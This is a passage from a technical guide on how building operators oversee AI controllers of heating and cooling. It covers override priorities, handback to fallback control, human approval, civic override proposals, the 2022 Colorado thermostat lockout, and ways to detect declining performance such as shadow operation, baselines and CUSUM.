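An operator's override should expire less abruptly, because the reason for it, such as a broken humidity sensor, may still apply. If the override ends at 3 a.m., the original problem could return with nobody there. For a comfort setpoint, the BMS could prompt the operator to renew the override at the end of the shift and, if nobody responds, release it after a warning. Overrides that protect equipment should stay until a person releases them. In both cases, a daily list of every filled slot at level 8 and above, with its age and source,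 would have revealed the 6.5 °C within a day. Keeping a fan off while a person works inside the casing requires a physical lock on the power supply rather than any software override.

*Narrow and Deep* describes checks that limit how far the AI may move a setpoint in one step or one hour. These checks do not prevent a sudden change when an operator releases an override. While the override is in place, the AI can raise its own setpoint from 7.5 to 8.5 °C in ten permitted steps of 0.1 °C, none of which reaches the chiller. If the operator had lowered the setpoint by 1 °C, releasing the override raises it by 2 °C at once. The rate limit should therefore also apply to the value that comes out of the priority array.

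### Operating limits that the AI cannot change

A bug or a bad update could remove operating limits that are built into the AI's software. The second check in Google's data centres still works when the cloud software is wrong, because the local control system has its own list of limits, according to MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*.

A BMS can guarantee the limits on such a list only when they apply to the AI's actions rather than to the results. It can keep the chilled-water setpoint from exceeding 8.5 °C by refusing any higher number, but it can't guarantee that no room goes above 60 per cent humidity, which also depends on the weather and on whether someone opens a window. Luo and colleagues' system for the Trane chiller plants could always obey limits on its actions, but it could obey limits on the results only if its predictions were correct.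 Limits on results therefore need room sensors and a rule that starts a handback when a reading stays out of range.

Limits on separate settings can also add up badly. *IOGRUCloud* lets its AI move a farm's temperature by 2 °C and its humidity by 5 per cent from the plan. Plants respond to the two together, through the vapour pressure deficit (VPD), a measure of how strongly the air draws water from the leaves:

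$$\text{VPD} = e_s(T)\left(1 - \frac{RH}{100}\right)$$

Here $e_s(T)$ is the most water vapour that air at temperature $T$ can hold, expressed as a pressure, and $RH$ is the relative humidity. At 25 °C and 60 per cent humidity, the VPD is 1.26 kilopascals. At 27 °C and 55 per cent, it is 1.60, which is 27 per cent higher, even though each change is within its limit (if the 5 per cent means percentage points). The farm system aims for a target VPD, so it would not normally make both changes at once, but its two limits alone would not prevent it from doing so. In an office, warmer chilled water and slower fans may each be acceptable alone but leave the rooms stuffy when the AI combines them. The list should also include limits on such combinations.

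*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated robots to test a separate layer of software between an AI agent and the machinery. The layer checks each action beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and lets a person intervene. In 1,000 randomised trials, it stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When execution drifted off course, it reduced the share of cases in which the agent carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent. Competing designs that also checked actions beforehand did so equally well, but they detected no violations during execution, whereas the new layer detected 61.3 per cent.

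The percentages do not apply to buildings. Checking that 7.5 lies between 6.0 and 8.5 is far simpler than judging a robot's movement, so it should fail less than 4 per cent of the time. But the gap between the checks before and during an action probably applies, because a setpoint that was acceptable at noon can be poor by three o'clock.

### A fallback that works without the internet

The fallback has to keep working through whatever stopped the AI. If both run in the cloud, losing the building's internet connection cuts off both. The Beckhoff arrangement avoids this by running the ordinary program in a local controller. That program writes its value at level 15 all the time, so clearing the AI's slot is enough to put the program in control.

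The indoor farms in *IOGRUCloud* instead run the AI on site. The savings therefore continue during an internet failure, but this doesn't help if the local computer breaks or the model starts making bad decisions. An owner with a local AI still needs conventional control that can take over. Qin and colleagues point to an older version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly verified controller can override one that performs better but has been checked less.

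Conventional programs can depend on the internet in less obvious ways, for example through an online weather service or a room-booking calendar. Zech and colleagues suggest working out the smallest set of sensors the control loop needs, then deciding what the system should do when any sensor's reading is missing or out of date. For the chiller, the program might set the water temperature from a rooftop sensor and use a fixed 6.5 °C if that sensor fails.

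The stored default needs the same care, because it applies when no other command remains. A default of 0 °C, left over from a blank configuration, would set the chiller to make water at its freezing point. A default of "off" for a ventilation fan could leave a full building without fresh air.

### The handback, step by step

A handback is a sequence, and the order matters. Suppose that the AI sends its last heartbeat at 14:00.

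1. At 14:15 the watchdog's time limit runs out, which triggers the handback. An operator's request, a room outside its limits or bad sensor data could trigger it too.
2. The local program blocks new commands from the AI and then freezes or releases the old ones.
3. The fallback takes control of the setpoints.
4. The BMS notifies a named person on duty, stating what happened, which equipment it affects and what is in control now. If that person does not acknowledge the message, it goes to the next name on the list.
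5. The person, or a program, confirms that the fallback's values are in use and that the equipment is following them.
6. The plant settles, and the operator avoids further changes unless something is going wrong.
7. Someone decides whether the conditions for returning control to the AI are met.

The operator has to block the AI before releasing its slot, because an AI that is still running will refill the slot at its next decision. Clearing level 10 without blocking the AI stops it for five minutes at most.

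Freezing means keeping the AI's last values for a short time. It suits a lost connection, when those values were reasonable and the fallback needs a few minutes to prepare. It also suits on/off commands, since releasing them suddenly could stop a chiller that the building needs. If the values are suspect, the program should release them immediately. A freeze needs a time limit, because otherwise the building stays under the stale commands that the handback was supposed to remove.

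The AI in the Trane trials chose 12 values, and a plant should release a group like that together. If the AI had switched off one chiller and raised the output of another, releasing only one of these commands would produce a combination that neither the AI nor the fallback chose. This can happen in BACnet even when a program releases all the points in one request, because the standard allows changes made before a failure to stand. If the sixth of 12 releases fails, five points return to the fallback and seven keep the AI's values.

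Step 5 therefore requires reading back every point. A message that the release succeeded is not enough, as the setpoints without a priority array show. The operator should also check the plant. If the setpoint is now 7.0 °C but the water is still at 9 °C half an hour later, there is a fault that the handback did not fix. The person on duty may lack the skill or time to spot this, but the screen should at least show which of the 16 priority levels is in control.

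How long the plant takes to settle depends on the equipment. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each change of controller, which is a rough guide for a chiller plant.

Before the AI resumes control, someone should know why it stopped, and fresh sensor data should have been arriving for a while. The operator should also review any overrides left from the incident and compare the AI's first proposed setpoint with the current one. After a brief network failure, the BMS might return control automatically once the AI has sent steady heartbeats for, say, an hour, but a person should approve the return after a bad decision. Without such conditions, a faulty connection could switch control back and forth all night, and each switch would add wear to the equipment.

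### Why a sudden switch can disturb the plant

When a slot in the priority array empties, the controller immediately adopts the next value. In the earlier example, the operator releases an override of 6.5 °C when the AI's value is 8.5 °C. The water is suddenly 2 °C colder than its setpoint, so the chiller cuts its output and may shut down, then has to start again as the water warms. A sudden drop in the setpoint can push the chiller to full output and start a second machine that the building needs for only ten minutes. Repeated switching like this causes the wear that Zech and colleagues warn about.

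A local program can avoid the jump with a temporary command. It writes the current 6.5 °C at level 9, just below the operator's command and just above the AI's. When the operator releases level 8, the value stays at 6.5 °C. The program then raises it by 0.1 °C a minute until it reaches 8.5 °C after 20 minutes, clears level 9 and leaves the AI in control. The same method works for handing control back to the BMS program, and the operator can interrupt it at any point by writing at level 8.

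This is enough when the AI only chooses setpoints, because the local PID loops keep controlling the valves. If the AI has replaced a PID loop, the fallback must also control the valve.

That transfer is harder because a PID controller adds up past errors. A controller that stands by for hours, watching an error it has no power to correct, can build up a large sum and demand a fully open valve as soon as it takes over. If the AI had the valve at 40 per cent, it would jump to 100. One remedy is to have the controller calculate only the change it wants, as the PID loops in *IOGRUCloud* do:

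$$u(k) = u(k-1) + \Delta u(k)$$

Here $u(k)$ is the valve position at step $k$, and $\Delta u(k)$ is the change the PID rule calculates from the latest errors. If the fallback uses the valve's real position as its first $u(k-1)$, it starts at 40 per cent and adjusts from there. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer.

Google DeepMind (2018) lists a smooth transfer among the safety mechanisms in Google's data centres. When the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, and the smooth transfer prevented sudden changes to the plant. In an emergency, such as a coil about to freeze or smoke in a duct, the safety controls should act at once instead of gradually, since wear on the equipment hardly matters then.

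### Approving each action or approving the limits

An owner can require a person to approve every command, or can approve a set of limits and let the AI act freely within them. Approving each command is rarely too slow for a building. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that temperatures and carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough to leave several minutes between adjustments. That is long enough for someone at a desk to answer, but not for someone repairing a fan on the roof. A person who answers late is also approving a command that the AI calculated from old readings. When conditions change faster, as in a server hall after a chiller fails, the first response has to be automatic.

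Workload is the larger obstacle to approval, as Google's operators found. At one minute each, 288 approvals a day would take 4.8 hours, and each approval in the Trane plants would have covered 12 values. Approval is practical if operators make fewer, larger decisions. Each morning, an operator could approve the AI's plan for the day, with a range for every setpoint. The AI would then need further approval only to go outside those ranges.

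The best reason to require human approval for an action is its consequences. In *IOGRUCloud*, the AI can't change the hours of light or move a crop to its next growth stage by itself, because either change affects the plants irreversibly. It can change the temperature without approval, since a later command can correct that. In an office, actions that need approval might include shutting down the only working chiller, reducing ventilation in a crowded room, and turning off the heating during a frost. The person giving approval may also know something that no sensor reports, such as that contractors are working in the plant room or that 300 guests are coming at six.

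Human approval adds little if the person has no basis for refusing. Zech and colleagues observe that facility managers cannot confidently override a decision they do not understand. Managers can hardly approve such a decision confidently either. Limits on the AI's actions work the same way at any hour, but they cover only the dangers their writers anticipated and do not adjust when the building's use changes.

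Every approval request also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Having the AI wait for an answer is right for a request to switch a machine off, but it may be wrong for a request to start a second chiller on a hot afternoon, when waiting lets the building overheat. For requests like that, the owner can decide in advance that the fallback will start the chiller by its ordinary rules if nobody replies within ten minutes.

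## Who should be allowed to override, and on what evidence?

Suppose a supervisory AI runs the cooling in a community centre, and on a hot afternoon the city runs short of electricity. The utility wants the centre to use less power. Older people at a card club upstairs want more cooling, and the owner wants to keep the savings that justified buying the AI. The operator has noticed a chiller switching on and off too often and wants to stop the AI until someone has inspected the chiller. City officials may want the building kept cool as a refuge for people who have no air conditioning at home. The building management system's priority levels determine whose command the chiller follows, but someone first has to decide who may send one.

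Shared sites such as Singapore's Punggol Digital District have the same problem. Each building there has its own operator, while district managers try to save energy across the whole site. According to Messe Frankfurt's *When Buildings Learn, and Humans Decide* (2026), people have to step in when an event or a safety concern in one building conflicts with the district's plan.

### A stop, a pause and a hold

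Rules on human oversight mostly give the organisation that runs the system the power to intervene. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, argues that the residents who bear the harm also need a way to stop it. The proposal has three levels and covers building management, traffic signals and electricity demand response (getting customers to use less power when supply is short), where a city runs them or contracts them out.

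| Action | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | Unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service beyond a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic-board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

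Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can order a pause or a hold, and they must cite a measurement that has crossed its threshold. The engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. Every override leads to a public notice, a log and a report, and a board hold also requires a plan to fix the problem.

Mushkani suggests four kinds of measurement, with example thresholds for three. An override could follow if the predicted rate of hazardous events reached one in 10,000 hours, or if a group lost access to a service for 30 minutes within a day. Each service would have its own minimum quality. The fourth measurement is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else, after allowing for each side's normal use:

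$$D = \frac{E[h(g)]\,/\,E[b(g)]}{E[h(\bar g)]\,/\,E[b(\bar g)]}$$

Here $g$ is the group, $\bar g$ is everyone else, $h$ is the harm, $b$ is the baseline, and $E$ means the average. In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity people wanted but did not get, and the baseline is their demand. If older residents go without 4 per cent of the electricity they wanted and everyone else goes without 2 per cent, the ratio is 2, which is above the example threshold of 1.2.

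An override switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already validated through simulation and drills. Whoever orders the override can't pick new settings. In a building, the fallback keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, and it does not turn the heating down at night while older people or other protected users are inside. For electricity, it rotates power cuts between areas and spares clinics and lifts. For traffic, it uses fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle. This is the most useful part of the proposal for a building owner, because people who are not engineers can stop an AI without knowing how to run the plant.

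### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the idea on invented data. In the first simulation, a utility is short of power for a day and has to cut some customers' supply. The original controller cut 76.5 megawatt-hours, including 49.7 from customers with medical or accessibility needs, although the published ratios imply that these customers made up only about a quarter of demand. The fallback cut the same total but took 14.2 from them, and the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69.

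A ratio of 0.69 means that the protected customers now lost a smaller share of their demand than everyone else did. Everyone else's share was about 1.45 times as large (1 ÷ 0.69), which would break the 1.2 limit if that limit also protected the general public. A city may well want to favour people who depend on medical equipment, but it should make that choice openly, because a limit on one group's losses doesn't limit the other's.

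In the second simulation, a community centre turns its heating down at 20:00, although older people stay until 22:00. When staff tell the system that the building is still occupied, this removes two hours of discomfort and increases energy use by 77 kWh, or about 1.1 per cent. The result is a good argument for giving staff a button that means "people are still here". It provides little evidence on whether city officials or civic boards should be able to override the system, since correcting the schedule would have had the same effect.

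In the third, the traffic signals on a grid of 16 junctions favour vehicle flow. With the fallback, the median pedestrian wait falls from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and the mean vehicle delay rises by 6.0 seconds, from 48.2 to 54.2. Buses also keep to more regular intervals. The mean pedestrian wait falls by 48.2 seconds, so with one person in each car and no bus passengers, people spend less time waiting in total only if there are fewer than about eight drivers for every pedestrian.

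These figures are not forecasts for a real city. City staff and community organisations helped choose the measurements and fallbacks, but they did not endorse any of the thresholds. The power shortage result also follows largely from the set-up, because Mushkani gave the original controller cost weights that disadvantaged the protected group, then replaced it with a fallback that forbids this.

### Fair at every step, unfair over the day

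Mushkani also offers a mathematical guarantee. If the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below 1.2 at every step, the ratio for the whole period is supposed to stay within that limit too. The proof works only if both groups spread their demand over the day in the same way. The illustrative figures below show what can happen when they don't.

| | Protected group: demand | Protected group: lost | Everyone else: demand | Everyone else: lost |
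|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, 20% cut for all | 80 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| Night, 2% cut for all | 20 | 0.4 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Whole period | 100 | 16.4 | 100 | 9.2 |

Both groups lose the same percentage at each step, so the ratio of their losses is 1 in both the evening and the night. Over the whole period, the protected group loses 16.4 per cent and everyone else 9.2 per cent, a ratio of 1.78. The protected group loses more because it uses most of its power in the evening, when the cuts are deepest. Similarly, a building that turns down the heating equally in every room each evening mainly affects the people who come in the evening.

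The remedy is to check a running total. A running total also suits the proposal's fallback for electricity, which rotates power cuts among neighbourhoods. While one neighbourhood is off and the others are on, the ratio at that moment can be very high even if the cuts are fair over the whole day.

### Who checks the measurements?

Anyone who controls a measurement has some control over the override that depends on it. The centre's temperature readings come from its BMS, which the operator runs. A predicted hazard rate comes from a model, and in many buildings only the supplier could produce one. A rate of one event in 10,000 hours means one in about 14 months of continuous running, so a board can't check the prediction against the building's own record during a 30-day hold.

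Mushkani wants operators to publish the measurements in near real time so that residents can cite them. This helps only if the measurements are accurate. If the sensor in the card club's room hangs beside a radiator, the published temperature will look comfortable while the players are cold. Someone independent should be able to visit with a thermometer, and repeated complaints should be enough to prompt a visit.

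The disparity ratio also requires someone to know who belongs to the protected group. A utility, for example, would need to know which homes have medical equipment, and Mushkani accepts that real use would need data-sharing agreements and privacy protections. Even with perfect data, the ratio does not capture some harms. It may be 1 when every room in the centre reaches 31 °C, and it cannot be calculated when only the older people suffer, because that would mean dividing by zero. A building therefore also needs plain limits on temperature and air quality, which would be enough for most complaints.

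### The locked thermostats in Colorado

A dispute over who may override a thermostat arose in Colorado in the summer of 2022, when the utility Xcel Energy remotely took control of the thermostats in its AC Rewards programme for several hours and blocked customers from changing them. Xcel had declared an energy emergency after a generating unit failed on a day above 90 °F (32 °C). None of the reports attributes the decision to AI. One man found the thermostat at his partner's home locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C) on social media.

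Xcel confirmed to the station that it had locked out 22,000 customers. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts the programme's Colorado enrolment at 22,190, out of 1.5 million Xcel customers. The lock therefore seems to have applied to nearly everyone in the programme.

These customers had joined voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year. They could normally cancel an adjustment, except, 9NEWS reported, in rare system emergencies. An Xcel vice-president said this was the first time in six years that they could not. The man with the locked thermostat told Denver7 he had no idea this could happen.

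Xcel Energy's terms for its Minnesota customers, on file with a regulator from 2019, show how such an exception can work, though Colorado's wording may have differed. Xcel could call a "mandatory event" only after a grid reliability coordinator had issued an alert that the power supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected needs. Xcel would notify customers by email, and could remove them from the programme if they opted out of ordinary events too often.

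This arrangement improves on Mushkani's proposal in one respect, by requiring someone other than the utility to declare the emergency. But its terms contain no comparable protection for people at home, such as an indoor temperature at which the utility must release the thermostat. Other utilities offer some protection. Colorado Springs Utilities limits its adjustments to four degrees and four hours, and customers can opt out. BGE, a Maryland utility, advises elderly people and those with medical conditions against its strongest option, which can switch off their air conditioning completely.

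Customers were still confused after the emergency ended. A woman in Greeley paid $99 for a service call when her home reached 80 °F (27 °C), and the technician found nothing wrong. According to a follow-up report by Denver7, Xcel told her she was not in AC Rewards, but she had joined an older programme, Saver's Switch, about ten years earlier. Other customers said they had never enrolled in AC Rewards.

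It is unclear whether the lockout drove people away. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of that year, but it does not report how many left or mention the lockout. In August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page told customers in Colorado and other states that they could opt out of "any event, any time", and did not mention emergencies. Yet Google, which makes Nest thermostats, tells Xcel customers that the utility may call a "critical rush hour event" if the grid is in serious need. If customers still can't cancel such an event, anyone who reads only the enrolment page could be as surprised as the man in 2022.

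### When an override hurts someone else

A civic board with the power to unlock all 22,000 thermostats could have cooled those homes but left others without power. Xcel Energy (2025) activated AC Rewards again during a hot spell in August 2025, and warned that the next step might be rotating outages of up to an hour. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, that demand above supply can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. An outage stops air conditioning altogether, as well as lifts and medical equipment that has no battery.

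In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy whether all its customers could opt out at once. Xcel replied that they could in ordinary events but not in mandatory ones (*Data Request No. 2-5*, 2019). A middle course is to exempt a few customers, which reduces the power saving only slightly. If every home in the Colorado programme saved the same amount of power, releasing 1,000 homes with medical needs would have reduced the saving by about 4.5 per cent.

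Mushkani's fallbacks can also conflict. The building fallback cools occupied rooms to 24 °C or below, while Xcel held at least one home at about 26 °C to protect the grid. If all of a city's buildings switched to that fallback on such an afternoon, they would draw more power just when the electricity fallback was rationing a limited supply. Both fallbacks exist to protect vulnerable people, and Mushkani leaves the trade-off to local deliberation without saying which comes first.

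A sensible order would put danger to life and health first, wherever it occurs, then basic services such as lifts, then comfort, and energy savings last. The community centre would then keep the card club's room cool and let its empty rooms warm up, which would give the utility some of the savings it wants. If the centre is the only cool place nearby for people at risk, the utility should look for savings elsewhere.

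During a 30-day hold, a plant like those in the Trane trials would forgo energy savings of roughly a tenth. That loss is worth accepting if the AI is harming people, but hard to justify if the complaint turns out to be about a broken damper.

### Can a civic board act in time?

The Colorado lockout ended within hours, and the simulated power shortage lasts one day, so a board of residents could hardly meet, hear evidence and vote in time. Mushkani's proposal is ambiguous about whether the fallback needs prior approval. The algorithm applies it as soon as a measurement crosses its threshold and then starts a review, but the policy text requires the city official or the board to decide on anything beyond an operator stop. Only the algorithm's version is fast enough in an emergency, and under it the board would have influence mainly by choosing the thresholds beforehand and judging their use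 afterwards.

A board is better suited to harm that builds up slowly. If pedestrians near a care home have waited 90 seconds at every crossing for months, there is time to collect evidence, and a hold gives the city a reason to fix the signals.

The four-hour operator stop, by contrast, may be too short. If an engineer stops a faulty AI at 18:00, the stop would expire at 22:00, when the plant room is probably empty. The proposal sets maximum durations but no test for restarting. In a building, the fallback should keep running until someone has found the cause, even if that takes several days.

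Privately owned offices fall outside the proposal unless a city contracts for their systems, so their owners have to create similar roles themselves. They can let the engineer on duty stop the system immediately, without having to justify it first. A senior manager who is not responsible for the energy budget could decide on longer pauses, and tenants could have a right to a written answer within a few days. If the owner also sells flexibility to a utility, that contract should state the highest indoor temperature the utility may impose, for how long, and which rooms it may never control.

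## How can operators tell that performance is getting worse?

The operator of the community centre noticed a chiller switching on and off too often, but gradual decline is harder to notice. An AI can waste a little more energy every month while the rooms stay comfortable. A dirty cooling coil can also raise the energy bill, so whoever sees the increase may blame the wrong one.

### Five causes that look alike

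Suppose a building uses 8 per cent more cooling energy than its operators expect for the weather. At least five things could explain the excess, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | One reading moves away from its neighbours | Compare it with a second sensor or a hand-held instrument |
| Equipment wear | The plant takes longer to reach a setpoint | Repeat an earlier test under the fallback and compare the response times |
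| Changed use | The increase appears at certain hours or in certain rooms | Compare occupied hours with empty ones, and ask the tenants |
| Model drift | Predictions get worse although the sensors and equipment pass their tests | Retrain a copy of the model on recent data and compare both on later days |
| Software update | Performance changes suddenly on a known date | Run the old and new versions on the same recorded readings |

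Returning to the fallback for a few days helps show whether the AI is causing the extra energy use. If the extra use stops, the AI's model or software is the likely cause. If it continues, the operator should check the equipment, the sensors and the way people use the building. This test can mislead the operator when only the AI uses a faulty sensor. For example, if the humidity sensor is faulty and the fallback ignores humidity, the extra energy use stops under the fallback, and the operator may wrongly blame the model.

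The farms in *IOGRUCloud* have two to four temperature sensors in each zone. When one reading lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the others, the system stops using it and flags the sensor for maintenance. If the standard deviation is calculated from all four readings, including the suspect one, no reading can lie more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, so the system would never flag a sensor. The standard deviation should instead come from the other sensors, or from a period when all of them worked. With only two sensors, the operator can tell that one is wrong but needs a third reading to know which.

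The farm system also tracks how long equipment takes to reach a setpoint. Its anomaly detector learns what is normal from the last 14 days, which works well for detecting sudden faults. A chiller that loses 1 per cent of its capacity each month would look normal compared with the previous two weeks, so to detect wear, operators should compare current performance with a test done at commissioning.

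*Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists hybrid working and company reorganisations among the changes that disrupt a building's AI. Operators cannot reliably count people from carbon dioxide readings alone, because the level depends on ventilation as well as on how many people are breathing out. The same 50 people produce a lower reading when the fans run faster.

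One of the other changes often causes model drift. For example, a model trained before a chiller wore out will poorly predict how the worn chiller performs. Retraining may improve the predictions, but someone still has to repair the chiller.

Updates can also be more frequent than operators realise. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a hotel system whose second version can replace its control model every night. They give each release a unique label and can restore an earlier model by copying a file. Their software also refuses to start if a saved model doesn't match the program, because it could otherwise restart with a blank model and send out meaningless numbers while appearing to work normally.

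### The response nobody sees

Even with perfect sensors, nobody can observe what the building would have done under the controller that was not running. The energy saving on day $d$ is

$$S_d = \hat{E}_d - E_d$$

where $E_d$ is the energy the building used under the AI and $\hat{E}_d$ is the energy it would have used under conventional control. A meter measures only $E_d$. Operators have three main ways to deal with the missing number, and each answers a somewhat different question.

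In shadow operation, the AI calculates its commands but does not send them. Ali and colleagues have run a controller this way on 104 units in a hotel since 19 September 2026. Every five minutes it calculates a position for each unit's chilled-water valve, which the software records. The trial has already exposed problems. The AI's commands jumped between extremes on small room units of a kind that was not in its training data. The fans in those units were off for 23 per cent of the readings, whereas fans were always on in the training data. Nobody could yet calculate the effect on energy use because a meter was broken.

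Zech and colleagues, the Innsbruck team, write that shadow deployment "does not work for HVAC". They don't explain why, but the likely reason is feedback. Suppose a room is at 25 °C, and the BMS opens the valve to 40 per cent when the AI would have chosen 60. At 60 per cent the room would have cooled, and the AI would soon have started to close the valve. In shadow operation the room stays warm, so the AI keeps choosing 60 per cent. Operators therefore can't use those commands to work out how much energy the AI would have used or what temperatures it would have produced.

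Ali and colleagues accept this limit. They say their evidence can establish that the AI is fit to take control, but not that it does better than the existing control, which requires a trial with the AI in charge. Zech and colleagues are therefore right about savings and comfort, but owners should not skip shadow operation on their advice. It costs little and can reveal erratic commands, missing data and slow software before they affect the equipment.

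Shadow mode remains useful after launch. A new software version can run in shadow beside the old one, and an AI that has handed back control can run in shadow until the operator trusts its commands again. Where the BMS program is the fallback and keeps writing its own setpoint at a lower priority, it is already running in shadow. A growing gap between its setpoint and the AI's is worth investigating, though the gap doesn't show which setpoint is better.

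### Taking turns

Alternating the AI with the fallback controller shows how the building responds to each. Both controllers operate with the same worn chiller and the same new tenants, so if the AI's advantage shrinks, the AI is more likely to be the cause. Wear could still be the cause, because worn machines running near full capacity leave the AI fewer options, as hot weather did in the Trane trials.

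An owner can continue this comparison for years by running the fallback every eighth day. An eight-day interval moves the test through the week, whereas a seven-day interval would always put it on the same weekday. If the AI cuts energy use by 10 per cent, running the fallback this often reduces the overall saving by about 1.25 percentage points. It also lets the owner check regularly that the fallback works.

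Running the AI in some rooms and conventional control in others is quicker but less reliable, because heat passes through the walls between them. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate five cold days in a building where an advanced controller runs only one quarter of the floor area. It lets that quarter cool down and appears to save $1.83. But heat flows in from the warmer rooms next door, whose heating costs rise by $1.21, so the building really saves $0.62. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the relative error is

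$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat flow per degree between the test rooms and their neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the heat flow per degree between the test rooms and the outdoors. In the example these are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the error is about twice the true saving. For a room with no outside wall, the whole apparent saving is false.

Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field studies in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the advanced controller ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms. Heat moving between rooms can also mislead operators looking for faults, because equipment next to a cooler test area has to work harder and may seem worn.

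### Predicting what would have happened

A predicted baseline estimates $\hat{E}_d$ from the weather and records of days when conventional control ran the building. Contracts can use this baseline to calculate savings, and operators can use it to notice decline. According to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), even the best building models often have energy errors of 15 per cent or more, about as large as the savings they are supposed to measure. The paper favours comparing measurements from two controllers, although weather and occupants vary from day to day. In earlier studies of whole-building control, the average cost saving was 15 per cent when researchers compared measurements and 26 per cent when they did not.

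Ali and colleagues did better than that at a second hotel, with 545 rooms. Their baseline is a regression that depends most on outdoor heat and humidity. Over 46 days not used to fit the model, its predicted total was within 0.07 per cent of the metered total. The typical daily error in their tests was between 8.6 and 13.1 per cent, so much of the total's accuracy comes from overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

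The same baseline failed a bias test over a different 43 days, when it was off by 7.85 per cent on average, above the limit of 5 per cent. In December 2025 the hotel used 26 per cent more energy than a year earlier at the same peak heat and humidity. The hotel was under conventional control during the test. If an AI had been controlling the hotel, the baseline would have made the AI look wasteful because of a change it did not cause. Retraining the baseline on 607 days of conventional operation reduced its error in total energy use from 6.05 to 1.38 per cent when both versions were tested on the same period, but an owner can collect such data only while the AI is off.

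Ali and colleagues also calculate how long a trial of the AI would need to last, using a formula from ASHRAE's guideline on measuring energy savings. A 10 per cent saving would take about four weeks to measure and a 5 per cent saving about four months. These times allow an uncertainty of half the saving at 68 per cent confidence, so a measured saving of 10 per cent would mean only that the true saving was probably between 5 and 15 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the same formula gives about three and a half months for the 10 per cent saving and well over a year for the 5 per cent saving. An operator who waits for the measured saving to fall from 10 to 5 per cent may therefore lose a whole cooling season.

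### How much do models drift?

Real records that cover many buildings, several years and known changes are hard to find. Raisch, Langtry and colleagues found none that suited their study, *Adapting to Change* (2025), so they simulated houses in Central Europe. Their models started from a network trained on 450 other simulated houses and predicted the indoor temperature over the next hour.

Age alone did not make a model less accurate in eight houses where neither the building nor the occupants' habits changed. Without updates, the model had a typical error of 0.110 °C in both the first year and the fifth. The best methods, with monthly updates, reduced the error from about 0.09 to 0.07 °C over the same years.

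Raisch and colleagues then simulated 40 houses for seven years. Each house had a 70 per cent chance of getting new insulation and windows, and its occupancy could change up to three times. Without updates, the model had an average error of 0.163 °C. Updating it every two months with the newest data and data from the same season a year earlier cut the average error by 35 per cent, to 0.106 °C. After a renovation, a method that normally used all past data worked better when it discarded data from before the renovation.

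Prediction errors were larger in summer, when the houses had no cooling and their temperatures followed the weather. An operator who compares July with January could mistake this seasonal difference for drift. The study leaves out sensor faults and worn equipment, and it measures prediction accuracy rather than control performance. Few people would feel a difference of 0.057 °C, and the results don't show how much energy a controller would waste because of it.

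In *From Data to Valves*, Ali and colleagues replayed 18 months of records from their first hotel through a temperature model that learns after every five-minute reading. The model's average error was 0.38 °C for air-handling units and 0.16 °C for small room units, with no upward trend over the last 25 days.

A steady error like this can hide a faulty sensor. If a sensor slowly starts to read too high, a model that learns every five minutes will learn to predict the faulty reading, and its error will stay small while the AI overcools the room. The hotel software limits how far any single bad reading can change the model, but a reading that is wrong by half a degree passes the range check every time. To detect such a fault, operators need a second model that does not keep learning, or an instrument that the AI does not use. Ali and colleagues' energy baseline is similarly independent, because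 it takes nothing from the AI's other models.

### Adding up small errors

A residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. If a model predicts 1,000 kWh of cooling energy for a day and the meter records 1,080, the residual is 80 kWh. One such day means little, but two weeks of them probably mean something has changed.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these small differences. The operator first subtracts the average residual from a period when the building worked well, then divides by the standard deviation from that period. This gives $x(t)$ for day $t$, and the test calculates

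$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\bigr)$$

starting from zero, with an alarm when $S$ exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ removes a little each day so that ordinary variation does not build up. It is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains. A mirror image detects falls:

$$S^-(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S^-(t-1) - x(t) - k\bigr)$$

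An unexplained fall in energy use can be a warning too, because a dead fan uses no electricity.

The illustrative table uses $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$, a normal average residual of zero and a standard deviation of 80 kWh.

| Day | Residual (kWh) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 152 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
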